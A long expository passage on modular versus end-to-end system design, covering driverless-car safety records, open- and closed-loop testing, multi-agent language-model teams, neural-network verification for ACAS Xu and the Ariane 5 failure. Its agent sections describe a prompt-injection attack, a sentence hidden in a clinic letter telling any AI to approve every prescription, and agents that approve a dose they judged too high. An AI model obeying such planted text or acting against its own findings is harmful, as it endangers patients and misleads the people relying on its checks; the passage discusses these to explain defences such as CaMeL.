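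Crash reports alone can't show how safe a driverless Tesla is, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Ten crashes could be a terrible record over 100,000 miles or an excellent one over 100 million. IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

### Why the records cannot isolate the design

Even complete figures for both companies would leave several explanations for any difference between them.

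| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras only |
| Maps | Detailed maps of the operating area | Avoids reliance on detailed maps |
| Where the cars drive | Selected cities, with the published comparison limited to surface streets | Wherever customers use the software, plus the Austin pilot |
| Supervision | Nobody at the wheel during the miles it counts | A driver, or a safety monitor in the Austin pilot of 2025 |

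Even if Waymo's crash rate were one fifth of Tesla's, architecture might explain none of the difference. Better sensors might have halved the rate, a carefully chosen operating area might have halved it again, and maps might have cut it by a further fifth, leaving 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 of Tesla's rate. If the sensors had cut the rate by more than half, with the other two effects and the overall difference unchanged, Waymo's architecture would have made its cars less safe.

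Reporting rules make crash counts hard to interpret even for one company. Infobae cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, but the federal rules have counted even very minor contact as a crash. Waymo says that 41 per cent of the collisions it has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. IIHS examined 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged that people would probably have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Comparing a raw federal count with police records will therefore make automated cars look much worse than they are.

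Tesla's change in design would make a better comparison, because many cars kept the same cameras while their software changed. Tesla would have to publish crashes and miles for each version and type of road. Even then, drivers might have used the newer version in harder places because they trusted it more.

### When a planner has to live with its mistakes

Researchers can control many of these differences in a test. In an open-loop test, like UniAD's, the software's plan never moves the car, so the next image comes from wherever the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the software's commands move a real or simulated car, and the software must then respond to the results.

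For example, a planner might aim 5 centimetres too far to the right every half-second. In an open-loop test, each new image puts the car back in the centre of the lane, so the error stays at 5 centimetres and the planner scores well. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up if the planner hasn't learned to correct its position. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so it would start to leave the lane after eight seconds.

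Open-loop tests can also penalise good driving. If the human driver overtook a parked van and the planner chose to wait behind it, the two paths would be many metres apart even though both were safe. Guan and colleagues' warning about planners that mostly ignore the cameras also applies to these tests. If the car holds a steady course in 990 of 1,000 clips, software that continues the current motion will be right 99 per cent of the time but wrong in the ten clips where somebody has to brake.

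Dauner and colleagues (2023) showed how much the type of test can matter. A rule-based planner beat the learned ones in closed-loop simulation, which was an important warning to researchers who had relied on open-loop scores. But this evidence is old for the field, and it concerns planners rather than complete cars. A test that gives every planner the same correct list of nearby vehicles can't detect information that a real car would lose before making the list, so it can't assess Tesla's main complaint about modules.

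A complete network is harder to test in closed loop than a rule-based planner. The planner needs only the positions of objects, which a simulator can easily update when the car turns left instead of right. The network needs camera images from the new position, which the simulator has to generate because nobody recorded them. If the images look wrong, the network may fail for reasons that would not arise on a road. The simulated drivers also have to react sensibly. If they only repeat a recording, one of them may drive into the back of a car that has safely slowed down.

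Later benchmarks have not settled the question. UAD's tests in simulated towns did not include a separately trained system for comparison, and UniTeD's comparison relied on recorded sensor data. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* concludes that the field still lacks standard benchmarks for comparing the designs fairly. It offers twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing between them, and counts their recommendation as right or partly right for seven of ten existing systems. This score measures how well the questions predict what engineers built, not whether the engineers chose the safer design.

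### A test that would isolate the design

A fair experiment would use identical cars, sensors, maps and computers. Teams with equal budgets would train four systems on the same recordings, with and without internal boundaries and with and without joint training. They would then test each system with and without the same independent checker. This would separate the effects of internal boundaries, joint training and independent checking, which Waymo and Tesla have combined in different ways.

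All the versions would first drive the same scenes in closed-loop simulation. Those that passed would then drive on public roads, with a computer randomly assigning a version to each car each day. The safety drivers would have the same training and would not know which version was driving. Researchers could count how often the drivers had to intervene, which happens much more often than a crash, but would also have to check that the drivers were watching the road.

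A comparison of driverless crash rates would take longer. The estimates below assume that two designs share the miles equally and that the better one matches Waymo's present crash rate. They are set to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The last column uses the roughly 51 million miles that Waymo added between the end of March and the end of June 2026.

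| True difference between two designs | Total miles needed | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| One has twice as many injury crashes | 73 million | 4 months |
| One has 20% more injury crashes | 1.3 billion | 6 years |
| One has twice as many serious-injury crashes | 4.4 billion | 22 years |

A company with a fleet the size of Waymo's could therefore detect a large difference in ordinary injuries between two designs fairly quickly. But the comparison would expose people who had not agreed to take part to cars with the worse design, so the company would first need to rule out a large difference in the supervised stage. Most of the evidence on serious injuries would probably have to come from simulation and deliberately difficult closed-track tests.

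The experiment should also include repairs. Each team would receive the same number of its own system's failures and the same number of weeks to fix them. The researchers would then rerun all the earlier scenes, along with new variations of the failures, and count the mistakes that remained and any new ones the repairs had introduced.

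## Whether splitting work among language-model agents makes it safer

A controlled comparison of modular and monolithic designs is much easier to run on software agents than on cars, where nobody has run one. Researchers can keep the model, the tools and the tasks the same and change only whether one agent or several do the work. Drexler's case for bounded services assumes that dividing the work makes it safer, and researchers have been testing parts of that assumption since 2025.

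### One prescription, checked two ways

An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a database search, reads the result and chooses the next step. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses one to check prescriptions, and a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to an elderly patient who has weak kidneys and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect and can cause dangerous bleeding. A single agent would read the patient's record, look up interactions, work out a safe dose, and approve the prescription or hold it for a pharmacist. Everything it reads stays in one running log, so it still has the note about the kidneys when it calculates the dose.

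A team could divide this into roles. One agent summarises the record, a second checks interactions, a third checks the dose, and a coordinator combines the results. Engineers can test the interaction checker separately on prescriptions with known answers. But the checker depends on the summary. If the summary leaves out warfarin, the checker will miss any interaction with it, even though it has done its own job correctly. Tesla's engineers complained of the same problem at the interface between perception and planning.

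Agents that each do part of a check form a chain of modules, whereas agents that each do the whole check act as backups. If each of the three specialists makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of cases, and any one mistake can harm the patient, the team makes a potentially harmful mistake in 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 per cent of cases. If two agents each checked the whole prescription with a 5.9 per cent error rate, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss a danger in only 0.35 per cent of cases.

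*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a general limit for the divided version. If *n* agents work on independent subtasks and nobody checks them, the probability of failure is at most *n* times that of a single agent. However, the single agent in this comparison has the error rate of one subtask. An agent that did all three parts of the prescription check would also have three chances to go wrong, so the theorem doesn't show that splitting the work makes it more dangerous. It is more useful for judging a coordinator. If each agent fails with a small probability *p* and the coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the team fails with a probability of about

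*n* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

With three agents, the coordinator has to catch two thirds of the errors just to bring the rate back down to *p*.

### How teams of agents go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven open-source systems, most of them built for programming or general office work. The researchers read more than 150 records of agents at work, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. Their three annotators barely agreed at first on how to apply the list, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.88 after they revised the definitions.

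Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks. The systems had different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The table groups the failures the researchers found, with invented examples from the pharmacy.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kind | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Repeating a finished step (17.1%) | The coordinator keeps requesting the same interaction check |
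| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%) | An agent works out that the dose is too high, then approves it |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%) | The coordinator approves before the dose check arrives |

The taxonomy has since grown to cover 1,642 records, which a language model labelled, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models will not be enough to prevent failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. They tried clearer roles and a different arrangement of agents, which improved one programming system, ChatDev, by 15.6 per cent but left it unreliable. Their evidence that dividing the work causes the failures is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because they did not compare these systems with a single agent doing the same tasks.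 A lone agent can also repeat a step or act against its own reasoning. The two kinds of failure that clearly require a second agent, withholding information from it and ignoring what it reports, together made up less than 2 per cent of the total.

Stricter separation seems to replace some failures with others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep their own private records. Repeated steps and lost conversation history, as Cemri and colleagues define them, do not occur there because both definitions assume a shared process. New failures arise instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

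Discussion between agents can also remove a correct warning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, a chain of agents produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. These single cases don't show how often either failure happens. A pharmacy could guard against the first by letting any one agent hold a prescription for review, whatever the others conclude, but this would cause more false alarms. If three checkers each wrongly object to 5 per cent of safe prescriptions, and their errors are independent, pharmacists will have to review about 14 per cent of safe prescriptions.

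### One agent against four kinds of team

The comparison missing from that work is the main subject of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), in which Kim, Gu and colleagues, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave one agent and each team the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. There were four kinds of team:

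- independent, in which three agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them;
- centralised, in which a coordinator assigns work to three agents and checks the results;
- decentralised, in which three agents debate;
- hybrid, which has both a coordinator and some discussion between agents.

The table shows average success rates for one agent and for two of the teams.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
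|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

On average across all tasks and all four kinds of team, using a team had almost no effect, a relative loss of 0.3 per cent. Financial analysis gained because agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time and combine the results. Crafting an item, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. One team had one agent search for the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and left a single necessary step for the third. A prescription check probably falls in between. Agents can check allergies and interactions at the same time, but if they recommend a different antibiotic,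 somebody has to recalculate the dose.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less firmly than that. When they account most strictly for similarity within each benchmark, they still find that tasks a single agent does well tend to go well in general, but the term that measures whether extra agents help less on those tasks is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). The threshold did correctly predict the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two benchmarks added later, which gives the conclusion some separate support.

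If the threshold is roughly right, any system good enough for safety-critical work would start well above it, where the study finds little to gain from a team of agents. A prescription checker that succeeded 45 per cent of the time, for example, would be useless in a hospital.

The study by Kim and colleagues doesn't settle whether a hospital should use a second agent as a check. They divided a fixed budget between the agents, so each member of a team could do less than an agent working alone, whereas a hospital could pay for two complete checks. They also counted every failed task equally, while a pharmacy would much rather hold a safe prescription than approve a fatal one. None of the six benchmarks involves medicine, and the paper lists medical triage among the settings that still need testing.

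### What "17 times the errors" means

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The single agent already failed on 53 per cent of tasks, so the first figure cannot mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as one agent.

The figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records, and the paper describes them as measuring the extra work that failures of coordination cause. This is hard to interpret, since the highest value belongs to the agents that never communicate. For completed tasks, Kim and colleagues put the increase in the error rate at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The average success rates they publish, 46.6 per cent for one agent and 37.0 per cent for the independent team, imply

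(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18.

The same calculation gives 1.01 for the team with a coordinator. So the coordinator removed most of the harm from splitting the work, but on average the team did no better than one agent.

The types of error did change. In 16 to 25 per cent of cases, single agents left out something they had already established, and adding a coordinator reduced this to 8 per cent. In the pharmacy, forgetting the warfarin would be an error of this kind, so the reduction could be valuable even if the overall success rate stayed the same. Agents in teams also made errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading each other's messages. These errors affected 2 per cent of cases in teams with a coordinator but 12 per cent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

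### Results on newer models

Kim and colleagues repeated the web research test on three models that they had not used to develop their formula for choosing an arrangement.

| Model | One agent | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The gains for the two Gemini models look substantial, but each score comes from 100 tasks, so chance could account for a good part of them. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results also inflates the gains. The formula did badly at choosing an arrangement for the new models, which is what a designer would want it for. It recommended the hybrid team for all three, and a debating team or a coordinator did better each time. On earlier models, it had picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing. Developers have since released stronger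 models, so an engineer choosing a design in late 2026 would have to repeat the comparison.

Some newer systems learn how their agents should work together, rather than having engineers fix the arrangement in advance. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which studies such systems on two open models, notes that they can settle on different arrangements depending on their training data and on chance, so it reports three separate training runs for each setting. Evidence in a safety case about one trained team may therefore not apply after the next round of training, even if the underlying model stays the same.

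### Separate roles and separate models

Two agents can have different instructions, tools and permissions and still run on the same model. Separate roles let engineers limit what each agent can do and see where an error entered. But the voting experiments with AI-written programs showed that copies of one model share its errors, so separate roles do little to stop both agents from making the same mistake. If the model has learned a wrong maximum dose for the antibiotic, an agent told to "check the dose carefully" will probably approve the same wrong dose.

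Kim and colleagues offer only thin evidence on whether the obvious remedy, using different models, keeps agents from making the same mistakes. They tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher. Twelve of the 13 combined a strong and a weak model from the same developer, so the results mainly show that adding a weak model can hurt a team. The experiment measured accuracy, not how often two models made the same mistake. The paper also reports scores of both 32 and 43 per cent for what appears to be the same team, made up only of the stronger Claude model with a coordinator, which makes the Claude comparison hard to trust.

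For some checks, the pharmacy can use an ordinary program instead of a second model. The program can compare the dose with a table of limits that pharmacists have approved. It will miss unusual problems, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Shared errors matter less when agents are separated for security. Suppose the patient's file includes a letter from another clinic, and somebody has hidden a sentence in it telling any AI system to approve every prescription. Language models receive instructions and information as the same kind of text, so a single agent might obey the hidden sentence. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

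*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that divides the work so that text from outside cannot determine which actions the system takes. In the pharmacy, it would work as follows.

1. A planning model receives only the pharmacist's request. It writes a short program that reads the letter, extracts the patient's medicines, looks up interactions and puts the result in the pharmacist's queue.
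2. A second model reads the letter and returns the list of medicines. It has no tools, so it cannot approve anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules before every action, such as a rule against sending patient data to an outside address.

The hidden sentence reaches only the second model. It could make that model return a false list of medicines, but it cannot add an approval to a program that the planning model has already written. This protection works more like the partitions in an aircraft computer than like a vote among critics. It depends on what each model can access and on the software between them, so it would still hold if both models were copies of each other.

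On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks that tests agents against prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantee. The same kind of system without the defence completed 84 per cent, so the defence reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. Some loss seems unavoidable. For example, if a pharmacist asks the system to do whatever the clinic's letter recommends, the planning model cannot write the steps in advance because it has no access to the letter.

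For a hospital, that looks like a good trade, provided the system passes the unfinished tasks to a person. But the guarantee covers only actions, so a letter that wrongly leaves out warfarin would still lead to a wrong result. Similarly, a small kernel cannot stop a detector from reporting the wrong distance in the correct format.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues generalise the security argument in their position paper, *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They advise against giving any one agent access to private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at the same time. They also warn that if the coordinator needs every tool and all the information to do its job, the designers have recreated the monolithic system in the coordinator. They suggest giving coordinators narrow powers, or using several that check each other. They accept that bounded agents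 will provide less general capability for the same computing power. CaMeL is a useful test of the idea because researchers have measured part of that loss of capability.

### When safe parts combine badly

The main argument against relying on separate agents is that each one can behave safely while the combination does not. Suppose a hospital and a family doctor both prescribe painkillers to the same patient, and each uses an agent that limits paracetamol to 4 grams a day. The hospital prescribes 3 grams a day, and the doctor prescribes another 3 under a different brand name. Both agents approve, and the patient takes 6 grams a day. Testing either agent more thoroughly would not reveal the problem, because both meet their specifications. The combined dose from both prescriptions has to be checked against the limit.

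*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed, so checking the components cannot replace checking the system. It adds that predictions can change the data that follow them. For instance, if the pharmacy's agents catch most dangerous prescriptions, doctors may become less careful, and the agents will then face more errors than the tests were designed for.

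Permissions can combine in the same way. It may be safe for one agent to read private records and for another to send messages outside the hospital, but not if the first can pass what it reads to the second. This is one reason CaMeL tracks data across the whole system instead of relying only on its two models to behave well. Any argument that separating agents makes a system safer also depends on the agents actually being separate. An engineer who treats agents as independent because the design gives them no way to communicate should therefore monitor whether they communicate anyway.

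## How the scope of the mission decides the architecture

Designers can settle much of an architecture before they choose a model, by working out what the system must do, where it will do it and what happens when it fails. The highway car works with three modules that pass a few numbers between them. If the same car has to drive through a town, those numbers leave out hand signals and half-hidden pedestrians.

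### From a mission to a design

A designer can get from a mission to an architecture in six steps.

1. State the tasks and the operational design domain, including who else may be present.
2. List the hazards, and decide for each whether stopping is a safe response.
3. Set a failure budget, which is the highest rate of each kind of harm that the owner will accept.
4. Mark the points inside the system where someone could write a specification that a test can check.
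5. Put module boundaries at those points, and train whatever lies between them as one piece.
6. Decide which hazards an independent checker can block. If the remaining risk exceeds the budget, go back to step 1.

The fourth step matters most. A boundary between modules can lose information, as Tesla's engineers complained, so it should compensate by giving engineers something they can test. They can test whether a module reports the distance to the vehicle ahead to within two metres, but nobody could write a similar specification for how a goose is about to move. The last step often leads to a smaller mission, because closing a road to pedestrians may be cheaper than building a car that never fails to detect one.

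### A haul truck and a robotaxi

Suppose one company runs 100 driverless ore trucks in a fenced mine, and another runs 10,000 robotaxis in a city.

| | Haul truck in a closed mine | Robotaxi in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users | Known vehicles under one traffic system, few people on foot | Anyone, including children and police officers directing traffic |
| Typical fleet | Dozens or hundreds | Thousands |
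| Driving data | Scarce and expensive to collect | Hundreds of millions of miles for the largest operator |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, though a loaded truck on a slope needs more room | Often, but not in a fast lane or in front of an ambulance |
| Where engineers can write a testable specification | At nearly every stage | For distances, speeds and physical limits, but not for the meaning of a gesture |

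The entries on mining, except the row on stopping, follow OpenAutonomy's *The Modular vs. End-to-End Debate*, a blog post that argues for modular designs in mines. The post does not discuss stopping.

Suppose both companies accept one death in 100 million hours of driving. By the 3/ε rule, either would need to drive 300 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate directly. If each robotaxi drives 5,000 hours a year, the city fleet would take six years. The mine's trucks, at 6,000 hours a year each, would take 500 years, so the mine needs evidence other than its driving record.

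It can get that evidence by testing encounters one at a time. Suppose a person or an unexpected vehicle gets in a truck's path once in 1,000 hours, while somebody gets in a robotaxi's path ten times an hour. If every failure kills, the budget allows

- the truck to fail in 10⁻⁸ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁵ of its encounters,
- the robotaxi to fail in 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁹ of its encounters.

The truck therefore needs about 300,000 staged encounters without a failure, and the robotaxi needs 3 billion. With ten vehicles each running one test every two minutes around the clock, the truck's tests would take six weeks and the robotaxi's more than 1,100 years. The rates are invented, and staged tests count only if they resemble real encounters. Realistic tests are easier to stage in a mine, where only a few kinds of encounter happen.

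The mine's specifications are also simpler. On a haul road, anything that is not a registered vehicle is a reason to stop, so the detector only has to report that something is in the road ahead, without telling a person from a fallen rock. Uber's car in Tempe kept changing its label for the woman it hit, but a mine truck could ignore such labels.

A checker can enforce the stopping distance if it has the slope. A truck travelling at 12 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second squared, stops in 36 metres on level ground. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, gravity cancels nearly half of that braking and the distance grows to about 71 metres. The mine can survey its roads and give the checker the slope at every point.

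For the mine, these answers favour separate modules with a physical check at the end. OpenAutonomy recommends the same arrangement, allowing learned models in perception and even in planning, and reports that modular designs such as Caterpillar's and Komatsu's dominate mining today. For the robotaxi, the answers favour a jointly trained core, because engineers cannot specify everything perception must pass to the planner. The physical check there covers only the hazards that physical measurements can describe.

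OpenAutonomy also claims that a conventional planner can cover at least 99 per cent of situations in a mine, but gives no accident figures. If a truck meets 200 situations in a shift, that leaves up to two that the planner does not cover. This is acceptable only if the truck recognises those situations and can stop safely in them, so the argument depends more on stopping than on coverage. The point about scarce data is more convincing, since a mine cannot collect driving recordings on Tesla's scale.

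### A monolithic network with a narrow job

A narrow mission can make a monolithic network acceptable, so it does not always call for modules. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to continue as it is, or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The system picks a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speed of each aircraft.

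Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks that hold for every input in a range, which no amount of testing can do. The networks consist of ReLU nodes, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Take a toy network with one such node, which brakes at

*b* = 6 − ReLU(gap − 4).

Suppose engineers want to prove that the system's braking value, *b*, is at least 5 whenever the gap is under 5 metres. Two cases cover every such gap. If the gap is 4 metres or less, the node outputs zero and *b* is 6. If the gap is between 4 and 5 metres, the node outputs less than 1 and *b* is more than 5.

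Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these nodes, so a naive proof might need 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It allows temporary violations of the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about a tenth of the nodes.

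| Property | Networks where it holds | Networks where it fails | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score (a good rating) for "continue" when the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Continue" is never the worst-rated advice under similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Never "continue" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Only "continue" or "weak left" after "weak left", with large vertical separation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

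The result in the first row took almost 110 hours of computing. The failures in the second row were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the specification. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

The tools have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu checks, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. The rules allow six hours for the whole set, or just under two minutes per check on average. However, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers there that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so a safety case should not depend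 on a single tool.

Image networks are much harder to check. On one set of checks for networks that classify small photographs, the best tool settled 80 per cent. On another set, which the organisers chose partly for its difficulty, the best tool settled 63 per cent. These checks also prove much less, typically only that slight changes to one particular photograph do not change its label.

That difference matters more than computing time. Engineers can write down what the whole ACAS Xu network must do because "the intruder is directly ahead" translates into a range for each of its five inputs, but nobody can translate "a child is about to step into the road" into ranges for the brightness of a million pixels. A faster tool would not help, because engineers could not give it a precise property to prove.

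The networks also depend on a module boundary, because other equipment must measure their five inputs. ACAS Xu therefore supports using a monolithic decision-maker behind a well-specified interface, but not a single network that runs from camera to controls.

### Correct advice can still end in a collision

The 2017 proofs covered single pieces of advice. But an aircraft receives new advice every second, and a series of turns may still end in a collision even if each turn satisfies its specification. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argued that engineers must verify the network together with the aircraft's motion.

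Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once and an intruder that flies straight. They started from every state in which the aircraft are at the same height and within 500 feet of each other, then worked backwards one second at a time to check whether the system could have led there from a safe distance. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles before running the networks.

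They found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred without the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. In encounters at the same height, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. When the height difference was shrinking, it took over 20 million simulations on average to produce one.

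Bak and Tran then narrowed the mission by limiting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, although the networks were meant to work at speeds from 100 to 1,200. Within the narrower range, they proved the rounded version safe in 32 minutes. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000, they found a collision at 964.

So whether a proof existed depended on the operational design domain. Few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second, which is about 1,100 kilometres an hour, so the mission the researchers could prove safe was nearly useless. Engineers run this risk whenever they narrow a mission to suit their methods. These networks were an early prototype, so later versions of ACAS Xu cannot be judged by this result.

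Researchers have since tried other ways to take advantage of the system's small number of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design that looks up the current situation in a stored table and runs the network only if there is no matching entry. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) puts upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network breaks a rule. These bounds would fit a failure budget well if engineers know how often each kind of encounter happens.

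A third approach doesn't use a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the table into a diagram of yes-or-no questions. To check a rule, engineers combine it with the diagram and see whether any situation breaks it. They can also write rules that compare two inputs, such as the speeds of the two aircraft. If a mission is narrow enough for engineers to compute every answer in advance, it may not need a learned model.

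### A module from an older rocket

Modules can also fail when the mission changes. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, because of a module that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The module measured the rocket's position and movement. Part of its software aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let controllers restart the countdown quickly if they halted it in its last seconds, and they had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

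The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. If the number had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, for example, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is too large for a 16-bit integer.

When the conversion failed, the module shut down, as its specification required. The backup, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the module's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

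The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and partly because they believed their values could not grow too large. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the module's specification.

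Full-system simulations could have exposed the fault, but the engineers used a software stand-in for the module, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted their technical reasons but saw a clear risk in treating equipment as validated because it had passed tests on its own or flown on another rocket.

The main weakness in the argument that a tested module can move from one product to the next is that its operating conditions may change even if its interface doesn't. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that suppliers state every restriction on a module's use, that engineers find the unstated assumptions in flight software, and that specifications include the flight path. It also recommended that no function run in flight unless the flight needs it. For the highway car, a supplier would have to declare that its detector worked only below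 120 kilometres an hour, even if the first customer never drove faster.

The accident also shows why the second step of the procedure is to check whether the system can stop. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense when hardware breaks at random and a working backup can take over. In this case, the shutdowns disabled two healthy computers in a vehicle that could not stop.

### One general system for every product

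GM, by contrast, plans one general driving system with every capability and intends to cut it down for each product, from basic driver assistance to cars that need no driver. The products would differ in capabilities, performance, operational design domain, cost and validation, but would share the same core architecture.

The best reason for this policy is that products with the same core can learn from each other's experience. Suppose a ladder falls in front of a car once in 10 million hours of driving. A product that drives 1 million hours a year would encounter this once every ten years, while a family of products that together drive 50 million hours a year would encounter it five times a year, and every product could benefit. GM also expects to avoid building the same capability twice, but it published no comparison with separately built products.

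A shared core also spreads faults. An update that makes it worse at detecting motorcycles may do so in every product at once. If the company sells eight products and updates the core four times a year, it would have 32 product updates to assess annually, each of which needs testing in that product's own conditions. Engineers could automate much of this work, but they could not skip it, even for a product whose customers never wanted the change.

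A cut-down product may also keep parts it doesn't need. A lane-keeping assistant made from a city-driving system might contain behaviour for junctions, and engineers would have to show that this behaviour never activates on the highway. Ariane 5's alignment software was this kind of leftover. The policy also loses some of the advantage of a narrow mission. Engineers might be able to prove useful properties of a small controller with five inputs, but probably not of a large general network with most of its functions disabled.

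The policy seems reasonable for products with similar missions, such as two highway assistants at different prices, if each has its own specification, safety case and checker limits. It would make much less sense for a mine truck, which shares few hazards with a family car and may not need the general system's most complicated abilities.

### When a larger mission should reopen the choice

Missions tend to grow. A robotaxi service adds freeways, or a mine lets contractors use its haul roads. After each change, the designers should return to the step whose answer it affects.

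| Change | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| New kinds of road user | Hazards, and how often encounters happen |
| Higher speed, steeper roads or different weather | The declared limits of every reused module |
| A larger fleet | The failure budget, since ten times as many cars with the same crash rate have ten times as many crashes |
| Places where stopping is dangerous | What the checker does when it rejects a path |
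| Events that an interface cannot describe | The position of the module boundary |
| New actions or tools | What the system has permission to do |

The last row matters most for general-purpose AI, where designers can limit a system by giving it bounded tasks. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that rebooks business trips. It may change a domestic flight by itself if the fare rises by no more than $200. Lowering that limit to $100 only removes actions from the permitted set. Adding a tool or role can create actions that nobody has reviewed, so Armesto and Kolb treat it as a revision of the permission itself. The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments, but its distinction between removing permitted actions and adding new ones is also useful for physical systems.

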